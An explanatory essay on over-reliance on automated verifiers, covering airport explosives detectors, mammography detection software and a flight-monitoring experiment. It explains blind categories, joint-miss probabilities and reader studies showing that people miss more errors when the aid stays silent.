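# Over-reliance on automated verifiers and the errors they cannot detect

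## Automated checks and the errors outside their scope

Airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' cabin bags. At a growing number of checkpoints, software analyses the same images and marks any area that might contain explosive material. *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems* defines an explosives detection system in aviation security as X-ray equipment that automatically detects explosives in baggage and raises an alarm. The screener uses the marked image to decide whether the bag can go through, but must also check for guns and knives, which are banned from the cabin. A bag without a mark has passed a check for explosives but may still contain a knife.

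Many other jobs have the same structure. Radiologists read mammograms on which a program has marked suspicious spots, editors read text after a spelling checker has run, and people who oversee AI systems review outputs that a classifier has already let through. In each of these jobs, a person is responsible for the final decision and sees the result of an automated check before making it. This can lead to over-reliance, in which the person searches less carefully than the limits of the check require. They may then miss an error that the software should have caught but didn't, or one that it could never have caught, and these two failures need different remedies.

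### Scope, blind categories and in-scope misses

A verifier is an automated check that either flags an item, with a warning or a mark, or passes it. Its scope is the kinds of error its designers built it to detect. A blind category is a kind of error outside that scope, which the verifier passes however well it works. An in-scope miss is an error within the scope in an item that the verifier passes.

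Current explosives detectors for cabin bags mark between 75% and 90% of bombs, according to earlier figures cited by Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. The 10% to 25% they miss are errors within the detectors' scope. Raising the detection rate from 75% to 90% removes more than half of those misses but doesn't help find knives, which are outside that scope.

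Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a check detects, and the figure means little unless readers know which errors it counts. At the airport where Huegli and colleagues worked, bombs make up half of the prohibited articles in the staff's routine test images, and guns and knives make up a quarter each. A detector that marks 75% of the bombs but no guns or knives therefore detects only 37.5% of the prohibited articles. Specificity is the share of sound items that a check does not flag. Huegli and colleagues put the false alarm rate of these detectors at 6% to 20%, which means a specificity of 80% to 94%. Prevalence is the share of all items that contain an error.

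A detector has a blind category only if its job includes threats it cannot detect. Passengers cannot reach the luggage in an aircraft's hold, so screeners of hold baggage look only for bombs, and a detector that marks only explosives covers every threat they have to find. In cabin baggage, the same detector misses other threats, which a person has to find. In an early critique of industrial automation, Bainbridge (1983) explained that such gaps arise because designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks that they cannot think how to automate. These may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designers may have given little thought to supporting them.

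The tasks that automated checks leave out are not necessarily the hard ones. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (2026) points out that guns and knives usually have well-defined shapes, which makes them suitable for recognition by geometry, whereas improvised bombs vary widely and can closely resemble harmless objects. CASRA, the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications in Zurich, reports that automated detection of guns and knives by shape is becoming available. Once an airport installs it, guns and knives will fall within the scope of its automated checks, and a knife they fail to mark will count as their error.

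### Where blindness comes from

Some verifiers lack the evidence needed to detect an error. An online form can check that a date of birth exists in the calendar and is in the past. But if someone born on 21 March types 12 March, the form accepts the entry. Better programming would not help, because the entry does not contain the true date. To catch the error, the form's owner would need another source of data, such as a population register.

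In other cases the evidence is present, but the program has no rule that uses it. A simple spelling checker compares each word with a dictionary, so it passes "Put the box over their" because "their" is in the dictionary. A reader can spot the error from the rest of the sentence, and a checker with a rule about context could flag it. A program that learns from examples may lack a label instead. For example, a classifier trained on images sorted into "gun" and "no gun" has no way to report a knife.

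A verifier can also have all the evidence it needs, apply every rule correctly, and still pass a bad item because the specification omits a requirement. Suppose a school uses a program to check that its timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once or two classes in the same room. A timetable that gives one class six hours of lessons without a break passes. The program has the time of every lesson and could test for breaks with a line of code, but the head teacher's specification doesn't require a lunch break.

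Engineers discover these gaps in different ways. Testers who feed the spelling checker wrong words will soon notice that it accepts a misused "their". The timetable program meets its written requirements, so they will find its gap only when somebody asks what the requirements were for.

In practice, a verifier often misses errors for more than one reason. The airport detector misses a knife even though its outline is visible in the X-ray image. CASRA explains that the detector works by material. It has no rule for shape, and its specification covers only explosives. Mammography software has a less obvious limit. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool that marks areas of a mammogram that may contain signs of cancer. Its makers did not design it to help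 readers interpret or classify those signs, so it cannot catch the error when a radiologist looks at a marked spot and wrongly judges it harmless.

### A cancer that the program misses every time

Mammography also provides a case that is hard to fit to the definitions. An earlier evaluation, cited by Alberdi and colleagues, put ImageChecker's sensitivity at around 90%, so it fails to mark about one cancer in ten. The program is deterministic, so the same version run on the same digitised films gives the same marks every time. Its 90% is therefore an average over cancers it always marks and cancers it never marks, whereas a good human reader who missed a cancer when tired might well catch it on a second reading.

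Alberdi and colleagues used this regularity to assemble a set of cases with an unusually large number of missed cancers, choosing from a repository that already held the tool's output for every case. The manufacturer had developed at least two new versions of the image-processing algorithms since the start of the clinical trial their study built on, so the researchers made sure that the old version had processed their cases too.

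A cancer that the program misses on every run is better described as an in-scope miss than as part of a blind category. The program passes it even when running exactly as written, but the designers built the tool to find cancer, so by their own standard the miss is a failure. The cancer also lies in a blind region, a set of cases that one version of the program always passes. The region stays fixed until the next version, and nobody has labelled it.

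The label matters because it affects what a supervisor can tell a reviewer. A supervisor can tell screeners that the detector looks only for explosives and that finding knives is up to them. CASRA's *Science Security* (2025) similarly recommends that screeners inspect the entire X-ray image after an explosives alarm, so that they don't stop looking for prohibited articles elsewhere in the bag once one object is marked. Screeners can follow this advice with any bag because they know what a knife is before they know whether the bag contains one. A radiologist can't act on an instruction to "look harder for the cancers that the program misses", because knowing which films it applied to would require having already found the cancer.

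A supervisor can give users only a rate for the errors a tool misses, and perhaps some examples. In the trial behind Alberdi and colleagues' work, the organisers told film readers how often the tool typically places its marks and showed them cases in which it often marks the wrong things. A reader who knows that the tool misses one cancer in ten can judge how far to distrust unmarked films in general, but cannot tell which of them contain a missed cancer, so the only safe response is to read every film as if the tool had not run.

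A region can become more like a category if developers can partly describe the errors in it. If they found that most of the misses were, say, faint masses in dense tissue, they could tell readers, who could then give such tissue a second look. Without such a description, experience is a poor substitute, because an update may change how the software behaves after a reader has slowly learned how one version does.

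Running an automated check twice does not help if it misses the same errors each time. A deterministic program that misses one cancer in ten will miss the same ones when run again on the same films. Two runs would let through only one in a hundred if each run missed one in ten at random. A second check helps only if it misses different cancers, and the human reader is supposed to be that check.

### How reviewers respond to flags and passes

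Researchers who study people working with alarms distinguish reliance from compliance. Reliance means acting as if all is well when the aid gives no alarm, and compliance means acting on an alarm. Huegli and colleagues measure compliance as the share of images with an alarm on which the screener reports a prohibited article, whether or not the alarm was right. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, 2021) describes a "cry-wolf effect" in which operators who have met many false alarms begin to ignore alarms. These operators have stopped complying but may still rely on the aid by treating every bag without an alarm as safe.

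An automated verifier usually raises no alarm for the kinds of error it cannot detect, so the main danger is that the reviewer will rely on the lack of an alarm. The important exception is what Huegli and colleagues call a miscue, an alarm that marks the wrong part of an image when the real target is elsewhere in it. For example, an explosives detector may mark a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife. They use the term "spill-over" for the effect that an aid for one kind of target has on how well people find other kinds.

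Neither reliance nor compliance is a mistake in itself, since most silences and many alarms are correct. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka defines an omission error as a failure to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error occurs when a person follows an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. A screener who overlooks a knife in a bag the detector did not mark might have overlooked it without a detector. To show that the aid caused the omission, an experimenter has to compare people who have the aid with people who do not.

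Two broader terms, automation bias and complacency, describe the habits behind these errors. Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than it deserves instead of checking it oneself. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its known failures warrant. The two overlap a good deal, and both depend on a standard for how much checking is appropriate. A person who seldom double-checks an aid that almost never fails may be using time sensibly.

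### The flight-monitoring experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the founding experiment of this literature, centres on the comparison needed to study omission errors. Skitka's NASA report gives the design and figures. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target continuously lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If nobody responded, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. The eight flights included 100 events requiring a response.

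Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could fail to detect events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid's message was correct for 88 events. It gave no message for six others, and for another six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The other half worked from the instruments alone.

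On the six silent events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The report's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%. On the six events with a wrong recommendation, aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times (about 65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

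The average numbers of correct responses show both the benefit and the harm of the aid. The report does not state the figures for wrong recommendations, but they can be calculated from the others by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Recommended the wrong action | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
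| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In the 1999 paper, participants with the automated aid responded correctly to about five more of the 100 events than those without it. They gained about eleven events where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong or silent. The abstract says that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Someone deciding whether to install such an aid would also need to know how serious each missed event is compared with the others, which a count of correct responses does not show.

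The aided students missed two in five of the events the aid left out, even though they underestimated its reliability. Afterwards, they guessed on average that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, so blind trust does not explain the result well. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, though a correlation among 39 people is modest evidence about causes. The aided students also did not use the attention they saved on the joystick task, where the two groups performed about equally well.

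The participants were students earning course credit, and the events were easy to see, since participants missed only 3% of them without the aid. A lump in dense breast tissue is harder to see. Commission errors, at least, also occur among professionals. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

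The aid in the student experiment failed to announce six events, all of them in-scope misses. Two were map points, two involved a single gauge and two involved several gauges, and the aid correctly announced dozens of other events of the same kinds. The students knew that the aid might fail but had no way to tell when. An experiment on a blind category would need an aid that never announces one kind of event, and participants who know this. Huegli and colleagues came close to that design when they gave professional screeners an explosives detector and asked them to find guns and knives as well.

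## What a passed check says about the errors that remain

When an item passes a check, the chance that it contains an error changes by a different amount for each kind of error. Suppose a batch of 10,000 items contains 100 errors of kind A, which fall within the verifier's scope, and 20 of kind B, which it cannot detect, with no more than one error per item. The verifier flags 95% of the items with an A error and, for simplicity, no sound items.

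### Bayes' rule for each kind of error

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passed item contains an error of a given kind:

P(error of this kind, given a pass) = P(pass, given an error of this kind) × P(error of this kind) ÷ P(pass)

P(pass, given an error of this kind) is the verifier's miss rate for such errors, or one minus its sensitivity to them. P(error of this kind) is the share of all items with such an error, and P(pass) is the share of all items that pass, here 9,905 out of 10,000.

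For A errors, the rule gives 0.05 × 0.01 ÷ 0.9905, or about 0.05%, so the chance of an A error has fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. For B errors, it gives 1 × 0.002 ÷ 0.9905, or 0.202%, so the chance has risen very slightly, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 495. It rose because the 95 flagged items, none of which had a B error, are no longer counted.

| | All items | Passed items |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 10,000 | 9,905 |
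| A errors | 100 (1%) | 5 (0.05%) |
| B errors | 20 (0.2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| B errors as a share of all errors | 17% | 80% |

When an item passes, the chance that it contains an error of either kind falls from 1.2% to 0.25%. A reviewer therefore has good reason to trust passed items more than unchecked ones, but only for A errors. Four out of five of the remaining errors are of the kind the verifier cannot detect.

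Real verifiers also flag some sound items. Suppose this one mistakenly flags 10% of sound items and, for reasons unrelated to the error, 10% of the items with a B error. Then 8,892 sound items and 18 items with a B error pass. That ratio is the same as in the original batch, which had 9,880 sound items and 20 with a B error, so a pass still gives no information about B. The other two items with a B error are flagged, but the flags point at something harmless.

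The result depends on whether the two kinds of error tend to occur in the same items. Some authors make many mistakes of every kind, and a document without spelling errors may come from someone who also checks facts. If half of the B errors were in items that also had an A error, the verifier would flag 9.5 of those items on average, and only 10.5 B errors would pass. A pass would then roughly halve the chance of a B error, even though the verifier cannot detect B errors. Using a pass as evidence against B errors in this way requires evidence that the two kinds of error occur together.

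### Adding a reviewer who relaxes

Now suppose a person reviews the original batch. Without the verifier, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors of each kind and misses 24. With the verifier, the reviewer catches every flagged error but searches the passed items less carefully and finds only half of their errors. The table shows the average number of misses over many such batches for both cases, and for a reviewer who uses the verifier but still catches 80% of the errors in passed items. The last column counts a missed A error as 1 and a missed B error as 10.

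| | A missed | B missed | Total missed | Cost if B counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 20 | 4 | 24 | 60 |
| With verifier, catching 50% in passed items | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 102.5 |
| With verifier, catching 80% in passed items | 1 | 4 | 5 | 41 |

The verifier nearly halves the total number of missed errors, even though the reviewer has relaxed. The total would still be lower with the verifier if the reviewer found only one in twenty of the errors in passed items, since the two together would then miss 23.75 errors. But missed B errors have risen from 4 to 10. If a B error costs ten times as much as an A error, the organisation is worse off with the verifier than without it, and this holds for any ratio above about three.

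Improving the verifier without widening its scope would not reverse this result. Even if it flagged every A error, it would leave 20 B errors for the reviewer, who would miss 10 of them at a cost of 100. The reviewer's own search matters more. If the reviewer catches at least 71% of the errors in passed items, the cost falls below 60.

A reviewer could also cut back only on the search for A errors. In passed items, that search finds a twentieth as many errors as it did before the check, while the search for B errors finds as many as ever. A reviewer who ignored A errors in passed items but still caught 80% of the B errors would miss five A errors and four B errors, for a combined loss of 45. This is possible only if the two searches are separate. A screener who glances quickly at an unmarked bag, for example, gives less attention to both knives and explosives.

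Software engineers face a similar problem when they count the faults that a testing method finds. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) weights each fault by the share of a program's failures that it causes. A method good at finding small faults can score well on a plain count but do little for reliability. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites an extreme case from a large database of problem reports on IBM systems, where a third of the faults were so small that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

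### Why a published sensitivity hides the loss

Someone who tests the verifier only on A errors will report a sensitivity of 95%, although the verifier flags only 79% of all 120 errors. A trial of the reviewer and verifier together can hide the problem in the same way. If the trial contained 120 A errors and no B errors, the number of missed errors would fall from 24 to 3, even with the relaxed reviewer, and the result would not show that this reviewer was now missing half of the B errors.

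Data from everyday use can make a verifier look even better because of verification bias, the distortion that arises when the result of a check determines which items anyone investigates further. If the organisation investigates only flagged items, it finds the 95 flagged errors but not the 25 that passed, and so calculates a sensitivity of 100%.

Also reviewing the passed items reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the count then includes only the errors that reviewers find. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 25 errors in passed items finds 20, and the verifier appears to have flagged 95 out of 115 errors, or 83%. A reviewer who catches half finds 12.5, and the apparent sensitivity rises to 88%. The verifier's record improves when people check it less carefully, even though the verifier hasn't changed. If an organisation quotes this record to its reviewers, it gives them another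 reason to be less careful.

To count the misses properly, an organisation needs a way to learn the truth about passed items without relying on the verifier or the usual reviewer. It can ask experts to examine a random sample, although with one error in about 400 passed items the sample has to be large. In medicine, missed cases sometimes come to light later. The British trial of ImageChecker, the mammography tool described earlier, used 60 cancers. Alberdi and colleagues report that 20 of these were interval cancers, which are discovered between one screening round and the next. A panel of radiologists had reviewed the original films and classified these cases as false negatives, meaning that the screening readers had missed a cancer. Screening had found the other 40, so without the interval cancers the set would have contained only cancers that a reader had already caught.

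ImageChecker failed to mark about 16 of the 60 cancers, which implies a sensitivity of roughly 73%, compared with the 90% reported in an earlier evaluation. The organisers chose the mix of cancers, so 73% is not an estimate for ordinary screening, and the two sets may have differed in other ways. Still, a gap that large shows why readers should ask how the cancers in a set were chosen. Follow-up also has limits, because in the trial a clear result at the next screening round counted as proof that a woman had been healthy. A woman whose cancer stayed hidden through that round would therefore have been counted as healthy.

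### Errors that both the verifier and the reviewer miss

The invented reviewer, working alone, catches A and B errors equally easily. Real reviewers find some errors harder to catch than others, and their value as a second check depends on which ones. Reliability engineers have studied this problem in systems with redundant components, where one component can prevent an accident if another fails. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same reasoning to a radiologist who reads mammograms with a detection tool. In their simplest model, the tool and the radiologist search the films separately, and the search fails only when both overlook the cancer. The radiologist then judges what the search has found without the tool's help, and can still make a mistake.

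Consider an error that the verifier misses with probability m and the reviewer with probability h. If they search separately, the chance that both miss it is m × h. Averaging this over all errors gives:

P(both miss) = average of m × average of h + covariance of m and h

The covariance measures whether the two probabilities tend to be high for the same errors. To calculate it, one subtracts the average m from each error's m and the average h from its h, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over all errors. The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for the verifier also tend to be hard for the reviewer, and negative if they tend to be easy for the reviewer.

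The batch of 10,000 items shows how much this term can matter. The verifier alone misses 25 of the 120 errors. Each of the three reviewers below would miss 24 alone, and we assume for now that none of them checks less carefully when the verifier passes an item.

| Reviewer's miss rate for A | Reviewer's miss rate for B | Missed by reviewer alone | Missed by both | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
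| 24% | 0% | 24 | 1.2 | −0.032 |
| 20% | 20% | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| 16% | 40% | 24 | 8.8 | +0.032 |

Multiplying the two average miss rates, 25/120 and 24/120, gives a prediction of five joint misses for every reviewer, which is correct only for the reviewer whose miss rate is the same for both kinds of error. The reviewer who is good at finding B errors lets through about a quarter as many as predicted, and the one who finds them hard to spot lets through nearly twice as many. An employer who knew only the average miss rates could not distinguish between the three reviewers.

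Littlewood, Popov and colleagues proved in general that two methods of finding software faults together miss a larger share of faults than the product of their miss rates if, and only if, the covariance is positive. Applying one method twice can never do better than the product, and the mammography program that misses the same cancers on every run is the extreme case. With two different methods, the covariance can be negative if each is strong where the other is weak. Strigini and colleagues conclude that a tool that was especially good at finding the cancers mammogram readers find hardest could be very useful even if it was much worse at finding most others.

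Evidence from software suggests that a positive covariance is common even when the two components are developed separately. In an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe in their 2001 review, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on each of 27 independently developed versions of one program. The versions failed together far more often than the product of their failure rates would predict. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

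Some inputs are harder than others for almost any programmer. Landing in turbulent wind shear, for example, is harder for flight-control software to handle than level flight in calm air. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, the programs fail together on 0.37%, over 100 times as often.

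The same reasoning applies to a verifier and a person, but a category the verifier cannot detect can make the covariance positive or negative. The verifier misses every B error, so the sign depends on whether people find B errors harder or easier to detect than A errors. For example, if the verifier is blind to knives but not to improvised bombs, and screeners recognise knives more easily, the covariance is negative. In mammography, where the tool and the reader look for the same disease, *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, reports a strong positive correlation between the tool's errors and the reader's.

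### Shared difficulty and the aid's influence

The joint-failure formula assumes that the reviewer searches in the same way with or without the verifier. Strigini and colleagues doubted that this holds for radiologists who can see the tool's marks, so they also built a model without the assumption. It uses two miss rates for the reader, one for cancers that the tool has marked and one for cancers that it has not:

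P(reader misses) = P(reader misses, given a mark) × P(mark) + P(reader misses, given no mark) × P(no mark)

They calculate this separately for each class of case and weight the classes by how common they are. In their example, which uses invented but realistic figures, 90% of cancers in the field are easy and 10% are difficult. The tool fails to mark 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers that the tool marks and 18% of those it doesn't. For difficult cancers, the rates are 40% and 90%.

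Suppose the tool's designers can cut its misses to a tenth, but only for one class. The table below adds the tool's overall sensitivity, calculated from the same figures.

| Version of the tool | Tool's sensitivity | Cancers that readers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.6% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 95.3% | 18.7% |
| Improved on difficult cancers | 93.3% | 17.1% |

Improving the tool on easy cancers gives it the higher sensitivity but hardly helps patients, because readers catch most easy cancers whether or not the tool marks them. Choosing between the two designs on sensitivity alone would therefore select the worse one. Even if a tool marked every cancer, readers would still miss 14% of the easy ones and 40% of the difficult ones unless their skills changed.

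Strigini and colleagues call the difference between a reader's miss rates on passed and flagged errors an "importance index", and warn that it can be large even when the tool has no influence on the reader. Suppose an analyst puts 100 errors into a single class, although 50 are easy and 50 are hard. A verifier flags 45 of the easy errors and 5 of the hard ones. A reviewer who ignores the verifier misses 10% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones. The reviewer would therefore miss 7.5 of the 50 flagged errors, or 15%, and 27.5 of the 50 passed errors, or 55%. The rates differ because most of the passed errors are hard, but an observer might conclude that the passes had made the reviewer careless.

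To tell whether the verifier affects the reviewer, the observer would need to know how many of the same 50 passed errors the reviewer misses without it. If the reviewer misses 27.5 either way, the verifier has had no effect. If the reviewer misses 27.5 without the verifier and 35 with it, the verifier caused the extra 7.5. *Computer Aided Detection* makes the same distinction. A tool may fail to help because it misses the same cases as the unaided reader, or its errors may make the reader's decisions worse.

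The formula for joint failure can include this effect as a third term:

P(both miss) = product of the average miss rates + covariance + influence

The influence term is the verifier's miss rate on each error times the increase that a pass causes in the reviewer's miss rate, averaged over all errors. In the batch of 10,000 items, the relaxed reviewer misses 12.5 errors. The product of the average miss rates accounts for five of these, and the verifier's influence accounts for the other 7.5. The covariance adds nothing because the unaided reviewer catches both kinds of error equally often. A supervisor in a real workplace who saw that reviewers caught only half of the errors in passed items would need a comparison group to divide the misses this way.

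The two causes call for different responses. If passed errors are harder for everyone to find, asking reviewers to work as if the verifier did not exist will achieve nothing, and the organisation needs another source of evidence or a differently designed check. That request makes sense only if the verifier has changed how people work. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that a tool can change how people work without shortening their search. A radiologist may notice a doubtful feature, wait for the tool's marks before recalling the patient, and then decide against a recall when no mark appears.

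The importance index cannot be calculated for a blind category, because it depends on a miss rate for errors that the verifier has flagged, and the verifier never correctly flags a B error. Measuring the verifier's influence on B errors therefore requires a comparison with unaided work.

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) makes such a comparison with data from a trial in which each reader examined every mammogram with and without the tool. It counts a decision as aided if the reader recalls a cancer patient only when using the tool, and as hindered if the reader recalls her only when working without it. The tool's effect on sensitivity is the share of aided decisions minus the share of hindered ones. In the batch of 10,000 items, the relaxed reviewer gains 19 detections among the flagged errors and loses 7.5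 among the passed ones. A trial that reported only the net gain of 11.5 would not reveal the loss.

Comparing a person's decisions on a single case with and without the tool proves little, because people are inconsistent. Someone who ignores the tool and has an 80% chance of catching each error on each occasion will, on average, catch 16% of errors only with the tool and another 16% only without it. These chance differences tend to cancel out across many similar cases, so a real influence appears as a net gain or loss.

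## What screening readers miss when the aid fails to mark a cancer

According to the 1998 labelling for R2 ImageChecker, the mammography tool discussed above, "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography" when readers use the tool as directed. Povyakalo and colleagues quote this statement because their own results appear to contradict it. The organisers of the tool's British trial told readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks. A reader who does this should find every cancer they would have found alone, so the marks can only add to the total. To test the claim, researchers need cancers that the tool failed to mark.

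### Two groups of readers, one set of films

In the trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without the tool, and the organisers found no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. Only about 16 of those cases were cancers that the tool had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The tool had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong areas on 11 (miscues), and marked nothing on the other nine.

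Twelve radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician read this set with the tool's output. All 20 had taken part in the trial, where the tool missed around 30% of the cancers in each set. In this set it missed two-thirds, and the researchers did not tell the readers. To make the session look like a continuation of the trial, they kept the number of cases, the number of correct marks and the tool's specificity close to what the readers had seen before. Some readers seem not to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five had found its marks more useful.

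These readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% when readers used the tool in the trial. To find out whether the missing marks had misled them or the cancers were hard to see, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films to 19 other readers without the tool's output. Those readers recalled 68%.

| Cases | Number | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without it |
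|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap between aided and unaided readers was statistically significant for unmarked and miscued cancers, but not for correctly marked ones. For seven of the nine unmarked cancers, at least 18 of the 20 aided readers failed to recall the patient. All 20 missed two of those seven, while six unaided readers recalled one of the two and four recalled the other.

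Alberdi and colleagues also asked six senior readers to look again at the 30 cancers, this time knowing where each one was. Based on the readers' comments, the researchers classed six cancers, four unmarked and two miscued, as probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, the aided readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and the unaided readers recalled 54%. For miscued cancers, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences remained significant.

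The researchers removed four unmarked cancers. The percentages imply that aided readers recalled the women with these cancers about 6% of the time and unaided readers about 36%, three times the rate at which unaided readers recalled healthy women with unmarked films. The cancers may have been visible after all, or something else on the films may have worried the unaided readers, since the senior readers had ranked these breasts as dense and most of the images as technically poor.

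### How much of the gap comes from the tool

The main weakness of the comparison is that readers were not randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study after seeing the results of the first, and recruited new readers because they wanted people who had not already seen the films. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers. The researchers considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but they may still have differed in how readily they recalled women.

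The table gives some reason to suspect this, because the unaided readers recalled more women in every group, including healthy women. The odds of recall (recalls divided by decisions not to recall) give a rough comparison across the rows. The unaided readers' odds were about 2.1 times the aided readers' odds for correctly marked cancers and for healthy women without marks, and about 1.7 times for miscued cancers and for healthy women with marks. The ratio was highest for unmarked cancers, at 3.2, but it drops to 2.4 without the doubtful cancers.

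Much of the gap could therefore reflect the aided readers' general reluctance to recall patients. If they were already reluctant before using the tool, the raw figures overstate the harm it did. The tool may instead have made them more reluctant, and the study does not show which happened.

Readers had a sensible reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. ImageChecker places about two marks per case and marks most healthy women's films, so a film with no marks is unusual. In each of the trial's three sets, between 7 and 13 cases had no marks, of which only one or two were cancers. In the new set, 27 cases had no marks and nine were cancers. A reader who had learned from the trial how much to trust an unmarked film would have trusted these too much. The same trust helped with healthy women whose films had no marks. Aided readers were right about 94% of them, against 88% for unaided readers,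 a significant difference.

### The same readers with and without marks

Each of the 50 readers in the original trial examined every case with and without the tool, so differences between groups of readers could not affect the comparison. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the trial to see whether its null result concealed gains for some readers and losses for others. They used the readings made without the tool to score both cancers and readers. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and measured each reader's discriminating ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 on this measure and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

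The researchers used these two scores to estimate the chance that a given reader would recall a given cancer with and without the tool. They then used a map of the difference to divide the readers and cancers into groups. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the tool raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257).

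The second effect is nine times as large, but it concerns far fewer decisions. Forty-four readers and 45 cancers make 1,980 decisions, so a gain of 0.016 means about 32 more correct recalls. Six readers and 15 cancers make only 90 decisions, so a loss of 0.145 means about 13 fewer correct recalls. Across these two groups in the trial, the tool did slightly more good than harm. A screening service would still want to know whether the tool was making its best readers less likely to recall the cancers for which it most needs them.

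The evidence that the tool made the best readers miss more difficult cancers is weaker than the confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues say their analysis was exploratory, and they drew the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were. They also chose the six best readers by their performance without the tool, which was probably partly luck. Alberdi and colleagues found that readers in this trial changed their minds about the same case between sessions in about 28% of decisions. Without the tool, the six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 readers recalled 29%. A loss of 14.5 points would take the six to about 26%, close to the others. If their lead was due to luck, it would shrink in the same way on a second reading, with or without the tool.

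Povyakalo and colleagues thought this objection was unlikely to matter much, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But the p value was 0.08, which is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. To settle the point, researchers would have to identify the best readers using one set of films and measure the tool's effect on them using another.

The reanalysis also does not firmly link the loss to missing marks. The tool had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones, so the loss occurred mainly where the tool had failed. But when the researchers analyzed correctly marked cancers separately from the rest, they found no significant effect in either group.

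### An experiment with current AI

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, repeated the test with a modern AI product made by Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The software gave each suspicious region a score from 0 to 100 and displayed those that scored 10 or more. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and placed false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy women's films.

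On the 14 cancers the AI failed to mark, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader went from finding ten of them to finding five or six. The abstract gives a p value below 0.01 but no confidence interval, and with only ten readers and 14 cancers, the true drop could be well above or below 32 percentage points. Most of the cancers were visible, since the readers had found them six weeks earlier, so invisibility cannot explain the drop.

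Everyone read without AI first, so any change in the readers between the two rounds would look like an effect of the software. The readers may have changed in this way, because they recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women with false marks in the second round, when false marks should push readers towards recall. Median specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%. As in the earlier study with ImageChecker, readers with the aid recalled fewer people whether or not they had cancer. A control group that read the films twice without AI would have shown how much of this was due to the second reading alone.

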